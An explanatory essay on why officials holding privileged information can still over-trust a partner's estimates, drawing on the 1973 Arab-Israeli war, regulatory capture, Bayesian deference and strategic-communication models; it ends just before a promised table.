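# How decision-makers with privileged information can still over-trust a partner's estimates

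## What it means to over-trust a partner while holding your own information

In early October 1973 the United States government had detailed reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations for war, but its intelligence agencies still judged an attack on Israel unlikely, in part because the Israelis did too. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense at the time, later said that Washington had disregarded good intelligence "partly because we turned to the Israelis" (Department of Defense, *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*).

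The same situation can arise wherever a decision-maker also receives estimates from a party it works with year after year. A bank supervisor reads a bank's internal risk reports and hears the bank's view of what they mean. An auditor has free access to a client's books but depends on the client to explain them. Government institutes now test AI models with help from the companies that built them. Each of these bodies knows things the public does not, but may still come to share the other party's beliefs.

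The decision-maker is the person or body that must act and has the final say. The partner is the ally, regulated firm, client or developer that supplies an estimate. The two have a continuing relationship, which distinguishes these cases from buying advice from a stranger. The estimate may be a figure for the value of a loan book, a probability of attack, or a flat judgement that a product is safe. Deference means adopting another's estimate in place of one's own, and the term implies no blame. Over-trust means giving a partner's estimate more weight than its accuracy, its overlap with one's own evidence and the partner's incentives justify.

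People forget overlap more easily than any other part of that definition. Even an honest and usually accurate partner's estimate may deserve little extra weight if it rests on reports the decision-maker has already read. Hearing that estimate makes the decision-maker more confident but provides almost no new information.

### Why deference is often sensible

The partner may have better access to the facts. Financial firms hold more information than their clients or regulators, as the CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative* observes, so a regulator must depend on them to some degree to carry out its mandate. The institute, a professional body for investment analysts, adds that it is hard to say objectively whether such relationships are essential or corrupting.

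Expertise is another good reason to trust a partner. American officials in 1973 regarded Israel's intelligence services as the best in the Middle East, and the historical essays in the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) describe their earlier record as remarkably accurate. An official who set that record aside for a private hunch would have been hard to defend. But a partner who knows a great deal about an enemy's tanks and aircraft may not know what the enemy's president hopes to gain by using them.

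A partner may also have more to lose from a mistake, as a country under threat of invasion does. That gives it a reason to find out the truth but no particular reason to pass it on, and it may have a separate interest in what the decision-maker hears. For example, one of the CIA essays raises the possibility that Israeli leaders deliberately understated their alarm because they feared that Washington would use the danger of war to press them into peace negotiations they did not want. This is an inference from Henry Kissinger's own account.

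### Privileged information and independent data

Privileged information is information the decision-maker can see and outsiders cannot, whether the decision-maker gathered it or the partner supplied it. Independent data is information that the partner did not produce, select or interpret. The two are easy to confuse because having either feels like knowing more than everyone else.

A regulator with access to ten thousand of a bank's internal documents has privileged information, and knows far more about the bank than any journalist or shareholder. But the bank wrote the documents. If all the valuations in them come from one model the bank built, the regulator has only one estimate of the loan book, and that estimate isn't independent of the bank.

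Independence also comes in degrees, because a partner can shape information at several points. An examiner who draws her own sample of loan files controls the selection, but bank staff still wrote what is in the files. A regulator that takes its own measurements but asks the firm what they mean gives up control of the interpretation, which may be the part that matters. Similarly, on the morning the 1973 war began, the American ambassador to Israel, Kenneth Keating, recalled that his side had asked the Israelis about the Egyptian deployment and what it indicated, and had been told it was defensive, according to *US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger on the Yom Kippur War*, an article from the Israeli research institute INSS. Washington already knew the troops were there, but it relied on its partner to interpret their presence.

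The danger is correlated errors, which two estimates share because they rest on the same data or assumptions. Suppose two analysts are each wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together about one time in a hundred, so their agreement is strong evidence. If both work from the same file with the same assumptions, they will be wrong together nearly one time in ten, and the second estimate adds almost nothing to the first. Their agreement alone doesn't show which case applies. Days into the war, Kissinger told his staff that American intelligence had expected no conflict and that this view "was confirmed to us by the Israelis separately", according to the State Department's *Minutes of the Secretary of State’s Staff Meeting*. The confirmation may well have come through a separate channel, but that doesn't mean it rested on separate evidence and assumptions.

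A less well-informed view can therefore be worth having if it is independent. In a letter written three weeks after the war began, the CIA (1973) argued that even where its analysts had not known the full picture, their assessment might have helped the reader to correct a mistake. The agency had an obvious interest in saying so, and it presented the idea as a theory and asked whether experience supported it. The reasoning about errors is sound, because an estimate that goes wrong in different places from the partner's can expose a mistake that a better estimate of the same kind would repeat.

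### Ignorance, deception, corruption and inaction

Over-trust has several neighbours, and after a failure observers tend to reach for whichever is nearest.

Over-trusting a partner, in this sense, means giving its estimate too much weight relative to your own evidence. A decision-maker with no evidence of its own cannot make this mistake. It is ignorant, and it may deserve blame for not looking for evidence.

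Deception requires a partner who knows or suspects one thing and conveys another, but a decision-maker can also over-trust a partner who is sincerely mistaken. Ray Cline, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau in 1973, described a sincere mistake passing from one government to another when he complained that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves", a remark that the INSS article takes from the minutes of a wartime meeting. Deception and over-trust can occur together, since a lie works only on someone prepared to believe it. Whether the decision-maker over-trusted depends on whether they had grounds for doubt, so someone fooled by a good forgery they had no reason to suspect has not over-trusted anybody.

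A corrupt official gets something in return for a favourable decision and need not believe the partner's estimate. Regulatory capture, in the broad sense, is a regulator's drift towards the interests or outlook of those it regulates, with or without corruption. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss prefer a narrower definition, which the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes. Under their definition, regulation must turn consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and must do so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". People can still disagree about what the public interest is. In the online magazine ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in the statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld.

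The broad sense draws heavily on legal scholar James Kwak's notion of cultural capture. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, argues that the outcomes of traditional capture can occur without any actual corruption. According to a separate ProMarket article, he has in mind regulators' tendency to adopt the positions of people they see as belonging to their own group, people they regard as higher in status, and people in their social networks. Any of these tendencies could also lead to over-trust. But capture describes a drift across many decisions, whereas over-trust concerns the weight given to a particular estimate. A captured regulator may know that a firm's figures are wrong and let them pass, while a regulator with no sympathy for the industry may over-trust the figures because it failed to notice that its own check relied on the same model.

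Inaction, the last of the four, is the hardest to recognise afterwards because the file looks the same as in a case of over-trust, with a warning that nobody acted on. A supervisor may have believed its own examiners but held back because it lacked the legal power to intervene, feared starting a panic, or expected its superiors to overrule it. Such a supervisor needed authority or nerve, not better data, so an inquiry that diagnoses over-trust will recommend the wrong remedy. The best evidence is usually what officials wrote to each other at the time about what they believed.

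### Why a bad outcome is not enough

If a partner is right nineteen times in twenty, a decision-maker who always defers should expect one failure in twenty decisions, and may still be doing as well as anyone could. Later observers will study the failure, but the nineteen successes produce no inquiries or declassified files, so a collection of famous disasters makes deference look far worse than it is. A decision-maker who accepts a poor estimate and happens to avoid a bad outcome has still over-trusted, but nobody will write about that case.

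Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Egypt's president had threatened war several times in the two years before October 1973 without starting one, and according to the CIA essays, it was reasonable to conclude from the evidence that he was bluffing again. The official post-mortem of December 1973 was otherwise harsh on the analysts, but it conceded that "what may seem so clear now did not, could not, seem so clear then".

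Scholars of regulation have encountered the same mistake. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that observers very commonly misdiagnose capture because they infer it from a result that suited the industry or from a plausible story. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become attorney general, assured a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would adopt the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the commission was captured, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one potentially interested observer predicted this. They compare the reasoning to convicting a son of murder because neighbours heard him quarrel with his father, when the quarrel justifies only an investigation.

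### Three tests

A charge of over-trust therefore needs more than a bad result and a close relationship. It has to survive three questions.

1. Did the decision-maker hold contrary independent data at the time?
2. Did the partner's estimate change the decision?
3. Did what the decision-maker then knew justify giving the estimate a lower weight?

The question about contrary data is the easiest to answer from documents, but people in the same government or agency do not all see the same papers. In May 1973 the State Department's intelligence bureau put the chance of war by autumn at "better than even", reasoning that Egypt had run out of diplomatic options, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified records. The following month the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned of war, and Kissinger told nobody at the State Department. So it always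 matters who held the data, whether the data reached the person who deferred, and whether they really were contrary. Troop movements that fit an exercise as well as they fit an invasion are weaker evidence than their volume suggests.

Judging whether the partner's estimate changed the decision requires asking what would have happened without it, and that question casts doubt on many plausible cases. Cohen and Davis (2012) explain the American surprise of 1973 largely by a theory of deterrence, under which an attack on a much stronger Israel looked illogical. Analysts who held that theory might have dismissed the warnings without any ally's influence. Regulation presents the same difficulty. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes of his own thesis that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them, and he found it hard to separate cultural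 capture from ideology. An official who believed in light regulation before meeting any bankers has not deferred to them. The most persuasive evidence is a dated change of mind. Keating's account contains one, in which a first telegram from Washington that was close to panic was followed by the American attaché's visit to the Israeli army and a reassuring briefing. Even this needs some caution, since Keating was explaining his own government's surprise to the people he held responsible for it.

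How much weight the partner's estimate deserved is the hardest question, because answering it requires a standard for the right weight. The partner's earlier record, its reasons to slant the estimate, and how much its evidence duplicated the decision-maker's own are all relevant to that standard, but the later discovery that the estimate was wrong is not.

These questions also help distinguish over-trust from other explanations. If the decision-maker had no contrary data, it failed through ignorance. If it had the data but the partner's estimate made no difference to the decision, the cause was its own assumptions, a bribe or a failure to act on what it believed. If the estimate did change the decision and nothing known at the time justified discounting it, the deference was reasonable but turned out badly, whether because of a convincing lie or bad luck.

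### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single method answers all three questions. Researchers can use formal models to calculate how much weight an estimate deserves under stated assumptions about accuracy, incentives and shared error. This supplies the missing standard, but it doesn't show what any real official did. Laboratory experiments come closest to measuring over-trust directly, because the experimenter knows the true answer and controls what each person sees. However, participants mostly give advice too little weight, while the case histories describe many officials who gave it too much. Most of the experiments use strangers and small stakes, so the contradiction may be less direct than it appears, but it still needs an explanation.

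Declassified records show what information officials had and what they wrote before they knew the outcome, so they are useful evidence of whether officials held contrary data and whether they changed their minds. But the records are incomplete. When the CIA published its essays, most Israeli records on the 1973 war and some American ones were still closed to researchers. Official inquiries can often compel documents and testimony, though they usually start from a disaster and look back for its causes. Statistical studies of supervisors and auditors include decisions that went well, which is a strength, but they rarely contain direct evidence of what the supervisor believed. A lenient decision could therefore reflect over-trust, sympathy, caution or a sound judgement that the bank was fine.

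## Formal accounts of how much weight a partner's estimate deserves

To work out how much weight a partner's estimate deserves, philosophers have asked what a rational person should believe after learning what an expert believes, usually assuming the expert is honest. Economists have asked how far to rely on someone who knows more but wants something different. Their answers depend on things a decision-maker can only estimate, such as how often the partner is wrong and whether it makes the same mistakes she does.

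### Adopting an expert's probability

The simplest rule of deference is to copy the expert. If a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60%, everyone who trusts her should do the same. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, states the rule as a condition on the listener's own probabilities, which in plain notation is

P(A | the expert's credence in A is x) = x

Credence means degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the upright bar means "given that".

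Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, points out that anyone who follows this rule defers both to the forecaster's information and to her judgement. They defer to her information because they assume she has everything they have and more. Her judgement is the way she forms opinions from that information, and it can be poor even when the information is good. A drunk forecaster, for example, may draw foolish conclusions from excellent data. Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes a database expert, who has more evidence, from an analyst expert, who is better at judging what given evidence supports. A bank is nearly always the database expert on its own loans, but it isn't necessarily better at analysing them.

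The copying rule fails when the listener knows something the expert doesn't. In Elga's example he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and his forecaster, unaware of this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. He shouldn't copy her, but he shouldn't ignore her either, since she still knows far more about the weather. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. If X stands for his extra evidence and E for her credences, the amended rule is

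P(A | the expert's credences are E) = E(A | X)

Elga's word for an adviser who deserves this kind of deference is a guru.

A decision-maker with privileged information is often in the cloud-seeder's position. An American official who knew in 1973 that Brezhnev had warned of war, and who thought the Israelis did not know, needed to ask what they would have concluded had they known of the warning. He had no reason to adopt their estimate as it stood. The easiest way to find out what a partner would conclude is to share the evidence and ask again. The partner's new estimate will then reflect that evidence, so the decision-maker should not count it again.

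Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right, even in the amended form. People would stop trusting a forecaster who confidently predicted a rain of eggplants, and even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because nobody is perfectly good at recognising perfect advisers. When an adviser seems exactly as good a judge as oneself, he recommends giving both judgements equal weight. To argue for this, he imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races without ever learning who won. If each disagreement left one friend 70% sure that she was right, she would end up convinced that she was the better judge, having learned only that they disagreed. Elga calls this absurd, and says a similar argument rules out giving a peer's judgement more weight than one's own. Partners who compare estimates for years therefore learn little about which of them is more reliable unless someone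 also checks the estimates against the outcomes.

### Letting the expert decide

The copying rule fails for experts who are unsure of their own expertise, as real experts often are. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such experts modest in *Deference Done Better*. Suppose an analyst is only 70% sure that her assessment is the one the evidence supports. A listener who takes it as given that her assessment is right must be 100% sure of that, so the listener can't also copy her 70%.

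Under a popular repair, the listener adopts the opinions the expert would hold if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too permissive. In one of their cases with two possibilities, the supposed expert always gives the true one a probability of only 20%. A listener who gives each possibility 50% is always closer to the truth, yet still counts as deferring correctly under the repaired rule.

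Their own proposal is that deferring to someone means preferring to use her probabilities instead of one's own for any decision one might face. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

My estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, is at least t

This must hold for every quantity X and every threshold t. It is provably equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on any reasonable measure of accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends that result to measures that score a whole set of opinions at once.

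Total Trust doesn't require decision-makers to copy a partner's estimate, so they can still use their own information. *Local Trust*, a blog post on the same theory, describes a slightly overconfident forecaster, Alice. The listener starts with a 40% chance of rain and moves to 70% on hearing Alice say 75%. Whatever the stakes, the listener would rather let Alice decide than bet on the original 40%. But betting on the 70% is better still because it uses what both of them know. Trust can also apply to some questions and not others, so a supervisor who trusts a bank's count of late payments needn't trust its forecast of house prices.

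### Whether an authority's view replaces one's own reasons

Some philosophers think that once a person has found a genuine authority, she should stop weighing her own reasons. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directives replace people's own reasons for acting. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. She argued that someone who conscientiously judges that an authority is more likely than she is to reach the truth should treat the authority's belief as a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". Arnon Keren has defended a similar account of trust. The main argument is that if a partner is right more often than the decision-maker, she should expect to do worse whenever she overrules the partner for her own reasons.

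Jennifer Lackey replies that an expert's testimony is one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. A person who has put aside all her other reasons has no way to notice when an authority says something outrageous. Christoph Jäger objects that people also want to understand things, and adopting a conclusion doesn't provide understanding. The legal scholar Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, criticises Zagzebski's strong version of deference and argues that only a weaker one suits a court, or any other setting where people can publicly justify their reliance on experts. Regulators and ministers work in such settings, and a bank's word alone is a poor justification to give a legislature.

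I think both camps are partly right, as a small calculation helps to show. Suppose a bank is as likely to be sound as not. A supervisor judges such cases correctly 70% of the time and her partner 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the partner is right about 79% of the time, so always adopting its verdict beats overruling it on a hunch, which supports Zagzebski. When they agree, the partner is right about 95% of the time. The supervisor's own view therefore never changes the verdict, but it does change the chance that the verdict is wrong, which is about one in twenty when she agrees and one in five when she disagrees. A one-in-five chance that a bank is unsound may justify another inspection, and a supervisor who had disregarded her own reasons wouldn't know about it.

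### A warning and a reassurance

To treat a partner's estimate as evidence, a decision-maker needs to know how often the partner would give it if the event were coming and how often if it were not. *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020) sets out the standard Bayesian method. The event's new probability is its old probability multiplied by the chance of hearing this estimate if the event is coming, divided by the overall chance of hearing the estimate.

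Suppose a defence minister thinks there is a 10% chance that a neighbouring country will attack, which is odds of 1 to 9. Her own intelligence service then finds evidence that is nine times as likely if an attack is coming than if it isn't. This multiplies the odds by nine, raising her estimate to 50%. She consults an ally, who tells her not to worry. The ally gives such reassurance in 90% of peaceful cases and in 60% of cases that end in an attack, so the reassurance is two-thirds as likely before an attack as in peacetime. The odds fall to 2 to 3, and she should lower her estimate to 40%.

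The reassurance has only a small effect because the ally would probably have offered it anyway. But if the minister overrates the ally and assumes that it reassures her in only 10% of attack cases, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of nine. Her estimate returns to 10%, where it would be if her own service had found nothing, so this one error cancels all her privileged information. She is unlikely to know the true rate well because it depends on how the ally behaves before attacks, which are rare.

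Copying the ally's estimate can be a mistake even if the ally is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 7% chance happen 7% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. With a 10% starting point and the true rates above, an attack follows about 7% of the ally's reassurances, so an ally that said "7%" each time would be perfectly calibrated. But a minister who adopted that figure would greatly underestimate the risk, because it is an average over all the ally's reassurances, and on this occasion her own service has found something alarming. Under Elga's amended rule, her estimate would be 40%.

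That figure assumes the ally's errors are unrelated to the evidence the minister already holds. If the ally has seen the same troop movements and always takes them for an exercise, in cases like this one it reassures her equally often whether or not an attack is coming, so she should stay at 50%. She can also go wrong by counting one opinion several times. If five officials each bring her the ally's reassurance and she treats each report as new evidence, her estimate drops from 50% to 12%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and many people make it in laboratory experiments.

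Roussos doubts that real policymakers can generally do these calculations. They would need a prior probability for every report that any expert might make, including reports on subjects they had never considered. His example is a weather app that suddenly announces a 30% chance of a hurricane in London. Most people know nothing about predicting hurricanes, and he argues that adopting the figure should serve them better than keeping their own guess. But he is defending deference to reports that raise no suspicions about the expert. He accepts that the circumstances of a report become crucial when the listener has to assess the expert and the claim together, as a minister with a contrary report of her own must.

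### Weighting two numerical estimates

Often the estimate is a quantity, such as the likely losses on a loan book, and the decision-maker wants the best average of two figures. Let s1 be the typical size of her own error (strictly, its standard deviation) and s2 the typical size of the partner's. Let r be the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in perfect step. If neither estimate is biased, the average with the smallest expected squared error gives the partner's figure a weight of

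w = (s1² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

and gives her own figure the remainder. To derive this, write the expected squared error of the average as (1 − w)²·s1² + w²·s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2 and find the w that makes it smallest. The table shows what the formula recommends in several situations.

| Situation | s1 | s2 | r | Weight on the partner | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
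| Partner twice as accurate, errors unrelated | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Same partner, with an added bias of unknown direction | 2 | 2.24 | 0 | 0.44 | 1.49 |
| Decision-maker's figure is the partner's plus noise | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partner's figure is the decision-maker's plus noise | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Equal errors, unrelated | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| Equal errors, strongly correlated | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |

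An honest partner who is twice as accurate as the decision-maker, with a typical error of 1 rather than 2, deserves a weight of 0.8. If the partner also slants its figures, typically by 2, and the decision-maker can't tell in which direction, the partner's expected squared error rises from 1 to 1 + 4 = 5, and its proper weight falls to 0.44. (If she knew the size and direction of the slant, she could subtract it.) If she kept using 0.8, her typical error would be 1.83, still slightly better than the 2 she would get by ignoring the partner. If she adopted the partner's figure outright, her typical error would be 2.24, which is worse than ignoring the partner.

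Overlap between the sources of two estimates can matter as much as their accuracy. If a supervisor starts from the bank's own valuation and adds only her own mistakes, her estimate deserves no weight. She should defer completely to the bank's valuation, because she has privileged information but no independent data. Conversely, if an ally only adds noise to reports that the decision-maker supplied, the ally's estimate deserves no weight, however confident the ally sounds.

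When the two parties are equally accurate, the best weight is one half at any correlation between their errors below 1. A higher correlation makes the second opinion less helpful. Averaging two estimates with uncorrelated errors cuts the typical error from 2 to 1.41, but at a correlation of 0.8 the error falls only to 1.90. A decision-maker can therefore give the partner the right weight and still be too confident in the result.

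Partners may well share many errors. Elga observes that the people we regard as peers on a controversial question tend to agree with us on related ones, partly because we judge their competence by those other views. A government that chooses its trusted advisers this way will find that they often agree with it, and will learn less from their agreement. To measure how strongly its errors correlate with an adviser's, it needs a run of past cases in which it knows its own estimate, the adviser's estimate and the truth.

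### Partners who want something

The formula treats a partner's slant as noise, but a partner with an interest in the decision chooses what to say. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such a partner can credibly communicate.

Suppose a bank's loans have a true value somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The supervisor wants to record the true value. The bank knows the true value and wants her to record a figure 0.1 higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the recorded figure and the one it wants. If the supervisor believed whatever the bank told her, a bank with loans worth 0.5 would report 0.6. She would learn to subtract 0.1, so the bank would add 0.2, and so on, until she could learn nothing from an exact figure.

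A vague report can still be credible. Suppose the bank says only whether the value is below or above 0.3. The supervisor records the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A bank whose loans are worth exactly 0.3 would like her to record 0.4, halfway between those figures, so it has no preference between the two reports. Banks with worse loans prefer the lower figure and banks with better loans prefer the higher one, so both have reason to tell the truth. With a bias of 0.1, no finer set of reports is credible, and at a bias of 0.25 or more, no informative report is credible.

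In this model, the supervisor allows for the bank's bias and is right on average, but she still loses information. Her typical error is 0.18, compared with 0.29 if the bank said nothing. She would do better to let the bank choose the figure, because it would then be wrong by exactly 0.1 each time. So it can be sensible to defer to a partner known to be biased, provided the bias is small and the partner knows much more. If the bias were larger than about 0.29, she would do better to ignore the bank.

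A firm may be unable to lie outright, because the law punishes false statements, but it can leave things out. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied this situation in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). The best response is scepticism, by which they mean assuming that whatever the firm has withheld is as unfavourable to it as possible. Suppose each firm has a safety score from 1 to 10 that it can reveal or withhold. Firms that score 10 will reveal it. Silence then implies a score of at most 9, so firms that score 9 will reveal theirs too. The same reasoning applies to each lower score, until only firms that score 1 have nothing to gain by revealing theirs.

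This works only if the decision-maker knows that the score exists, knows which way the firm would like her to err, and is as suspicious as the theory requires. Participants in experiments often aren't suspicious enough. A regulator who sees ten thousand internal documents may not know that another test was run and left out. Milgrom and Roberts found that a second informed party can make up for such gaps if its interests are sufficiently opposed to the first's, because it then has a reason to reveal what the first hid. Simply adding more interested parties doesn't generally protect a naive decision-maker.

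### Why trust reduces checking

Decision-makers also choose how much to find out for themselves. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A minister who signs whatever her ally recommends keeps formal authority, but the ally has real authority.

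A simple version of their model shows how this comes about. The right choice is worth B to the decision-maker. If she puts effort E into checking, she discovers the right choice with probability E, at a cost of E²B. The partner discovers its own favourite option with probability e. If she has learned nothing herself, she accepts what it proposes. Congruence, written a, is the probability that the partner's favourite option is also the right one for her. If neither of them learns anything, or if the partner's option is wrong for her, she gains nothing. Her expected gain is

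E·B + (1 − E)·a·e·B − E²·B

A little more checking brings her closer to B. But part of that benefit is wasted, because the partner would have led her to the right choice anyway with probability a·e. The net benefit of extra effort is therefore (1 − a·e)·B, while the extra cost is 2E·B. Setting the two equal gives her best level of effort:

E = (1 − a·e) / 2

Suppose the partner's effort e is 0.8. A decision-maker who believes congruence is 0.5 will choose a checking effort of E = 0.30. If she comes to believe congruence is 0.9, she will choose E = 0.14. Her checking falls by more than half because she has less to gain from checking a partner that seems to share her aims.

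If she is mistaken and the true congruence is still 0.5, the chance that she approves an option that suits only the partner rises from 28% to 34%. Her expected gain falls by just 5%, partly because she devotes fewer resources to checking. But this version of the model assumes that a bad choice merely gains her nothing, and the loss could be far larger if the choice led to an invasion or a bank failure. She will also have fewer chances to discover that the partner's aims differ from hers. The model omits this effect because it covers only one decision. Over a long relationship, a mistaken belief in congruence could last for years because it discourages the checks that would correct it.

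Checking a partner's estimates more closely can leave both the decision-maker and the partner knowing less. Aghion and Tirole point out that a partner who expects the decision-maker to overrule it has less reason to gather information.

### From the models to real officials

None of these models shows whether officials reason this way. *Authority or Autonomy?*, a review of work in philosophy and psychology, distinguishes when people ought to defer to experts from when they are willing to. According to the review, philosophers have mostly studied the first question and psychologists the second.

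Even a decision-maker who wanted to follow the theory would often lack the data. Suppose the minister's ally has faced three attacks and gave false reassurance before one of them. That record is almost equally likely whether the ally gives false reassurance before 10% of attacks or 60%, yet the minister should put the chance of attack at 10% in the first case and 40% in the second. An observer applying the theory afterwards has the same problem, and can confidently identify only fairly extreme cases of over-trust.

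Beliefs are also hard to infer from conduct. In the checking model, the official's checking effort depends on congruence and the partner's effort only through their product, a·e. An official who rarely checks may trust the partner's motives, or may think the partner so diligent that checking is pointless. She may also find checking more burdensome than the model assumes. An outsider who sees only that she didn't check can't tell which explanation is right.

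The economic models also assume that decision-makers understand their partners' incentives and draw the correct conclusions. Crawford and Sobel's supervisor discounts the bank's report by exactly the right amount, so she never over-trusts it. Such a model produces over-trust only if one adds a mistaken belief about the partner's accuracy, its bias, or the overlap between its evidence and the decision-maker's. The models don't explain why an intelligent official with good information of her own would hold such a belief, though one possibility is that she finds it pleasant or useful.

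## Theories of why decision-makers want to believe a partner

A minister who wants a quiet year, or a supervisor who approved a bank's expansion, has reason to hope that the partner's reassuring estimate is right, but hope alone usually doesn't produce belief. The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people reach the conclusions they want only as far as they can justify them to an imagined impartial observer. If they can't make a plausible case, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

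In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a conclusion search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and don't notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. The wish may only affect which question they ask. An official who asks "Is this an exercise?" will tend to look for signs of an exercise, because people testing any hypothesis tend to look for cases that fit it. If she had asked "Is this an invasion?", she might have found enough in the same file to support that too.

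A respected partner's estimate makes it easier for the official to justify what she wants to believe. She doesn't have to come up with her own reason to think the troops are harmless, because an ally with a good record has given her one. She can truthfully cite that record to her colleagues, and later to an inquiry. Every part of her case may be sound, but she would have examined the ally's estimate much more closely if it had been alarming.

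Privileged information may not protect decision-makers from believing what they want to believe about a partner. Several studies found that people think better of someone they expect to date, but Kunda noted that the effect was absent in a study where participants knew little about the person beyond tastes in things like food and colours. She concluded that people need enough material to construct a justification. One negative result is weak support, but if she was right, more information gives officials who want to trust a partner more material to justify doing so. High stakes may not protect them either. Kunda suspected that people who would suffer badly from a mistake might work harder to justify the belief they wanted, although nobody had yet tested this properly.

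In the 1970s, critics argued that such results could be explained without wishes. Someone who has usually succeeded can reasonably blame a failure on bad luck, and an official can reasonably prefer a reliable ally's view to one odd report of her own. Kunda's best answer came from experiments that randomly assigned what participants would want to believe. In one, participants saw a man answer history questions perfectly. Those who expected him to be their quiz partner rated him more highly than those who expected him to be their opponent, although both groups had the same evidence and no reason to differ in their prior beliefs.

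Government records lack random assignment, but they may show how officials treated a partner that sometimes warned and sometimes reassured. A Bayesian who knows that the partner reassures too readily will give its rare warnings more weight than its reassurances. If an official gives the reassurances more weight, wishful thinking is a likely explanation.

### Beliefs that people value

In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) treat beliefs as goods that people hold partly for their benefits. People trade accuracy against desirability, usually without realising it. The benefits can be emotional, since hope feels better than dread, or practical. Confidence helps people persevere with difficult work, and believing their own message makes them better at convincing others. A diplomat who has to defend an alliance in public may therefore find it useful to believe what the ally tells her.

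In standard economics, free information can't make a person worse off because she can always ignore it, but it can if she values some beliefs for their own sake. She may then avoid sources that could bring bad news, or explain the news away. Bénabou and Tirole describe people who act as if all is well and then treat their own conduct as evidence that it is. For example, a supervisor who has allowed a bank to pay a dividend might later remember her approval as a sign that the bank was sound.

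The more a person has invested in something she can't easily sell, the more she is tempted to discount bad news about it. A long partnership is often this kind of investment, because officials have built careers and procedures around it. Someone who has persuaded herself that the investment is good will also tend to add to it, which gives her more reason to keep believing. Her confidence in the partner may therefore rise soon after she commits to it, before it has supplied any further estimates, whereas a Bayesian's confidence would stay the same. This comparison is clearest when someone else made the commitment for her, perhaps through a reorganisation that assigned her to a particular bank, because people usually choose partners they already think well of.

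Bénabou and Tirole don't think being intelligent offers much protection against motivated belief, since able people can be especially good at explaining evidence away. They regard anger as a better sign of motivated belief than error is. An official might sensibly decline a second opinion because she has no time to read it, but a Bayesian would have no reason to resent the offer. Her anger alone doesn't prove that she is protecting a belief, though, since she may be defending her territory or her ally's honour.

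### How denial spreads

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, built a formal model of how such beliefs spread among people engaged in a joint project. It has four steps.

1. Everyone receives the same signal, which is either good or bad news about the project.
2. Each person accepts bad news or discounts it, consciously or not.
3. Each person decides whether to keep putting effort into the project. While waiting for the result, she feels hope or dread in proportion to the outcome she expects.
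4. The result arrives. Each person's payoff depends partly on her own effort and partly on everyone else's.

Discounting bad news makes the wait more pleasant, but it also leads a person to put effort into a project she should have abandoned. Even if she knows she tends to discount bad news and so trusts her own optimism less, she still can't fully recover the news she has put out of mind.

A simplified illustration, which is not Bénabou's own model, shows the trade-off. Suppose that a loss of 100 is coming and the decision-maker can avert an amount a by acting now. If she faces the facts, she suffers the remaining loss, plus dread equal to half of it:

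Cost of facing the facts = 1.5 × (100 − a)

If she denies the danger, she feels no dread but does nothing, and later suffers the whole loss of 100. If she faces it and can avert an amount a of that loss, her total burden is 1.5 × (100 − a), so denial leaves her better off when a is less than about 33. Facing the danger would give a total of 120 if she could avert only 20, but 75 if she could avert 50, in which case she would do better to face it.

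Kunda's point about justification fits into the same calculation. Suppose a weak excuse removes only half the dread of the full loss. Under denial, her loss and remaining dread then total 125, so denial is worthwhile only when she can avert less than about 17 of the loss. A respected partner's reassurance that removes all the dread raises this limit to 33, which makes denial attractive in cases where a weaker excuse would not.

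Bénabou's main result, which he calls the Mutually Assured Delusion principle, is that denial spreads when it harms others and limits itself when it helps them. If other people's denial harms you, you have more to dread from the bad news and are more tempted to deny it too. If their denial benefits you, the news becomes easier to face. His example of self-limiting denial is a bank whose staff keep issuing ordinary mortgages in a mild recession, when the loans are still worthwhile for the bank as a whole. His examples of contagious denial include Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, where persisting with a failing strategy made everyone's losses larger.

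The table extends the illustration to a decision-maker with a partner who is also in denial.

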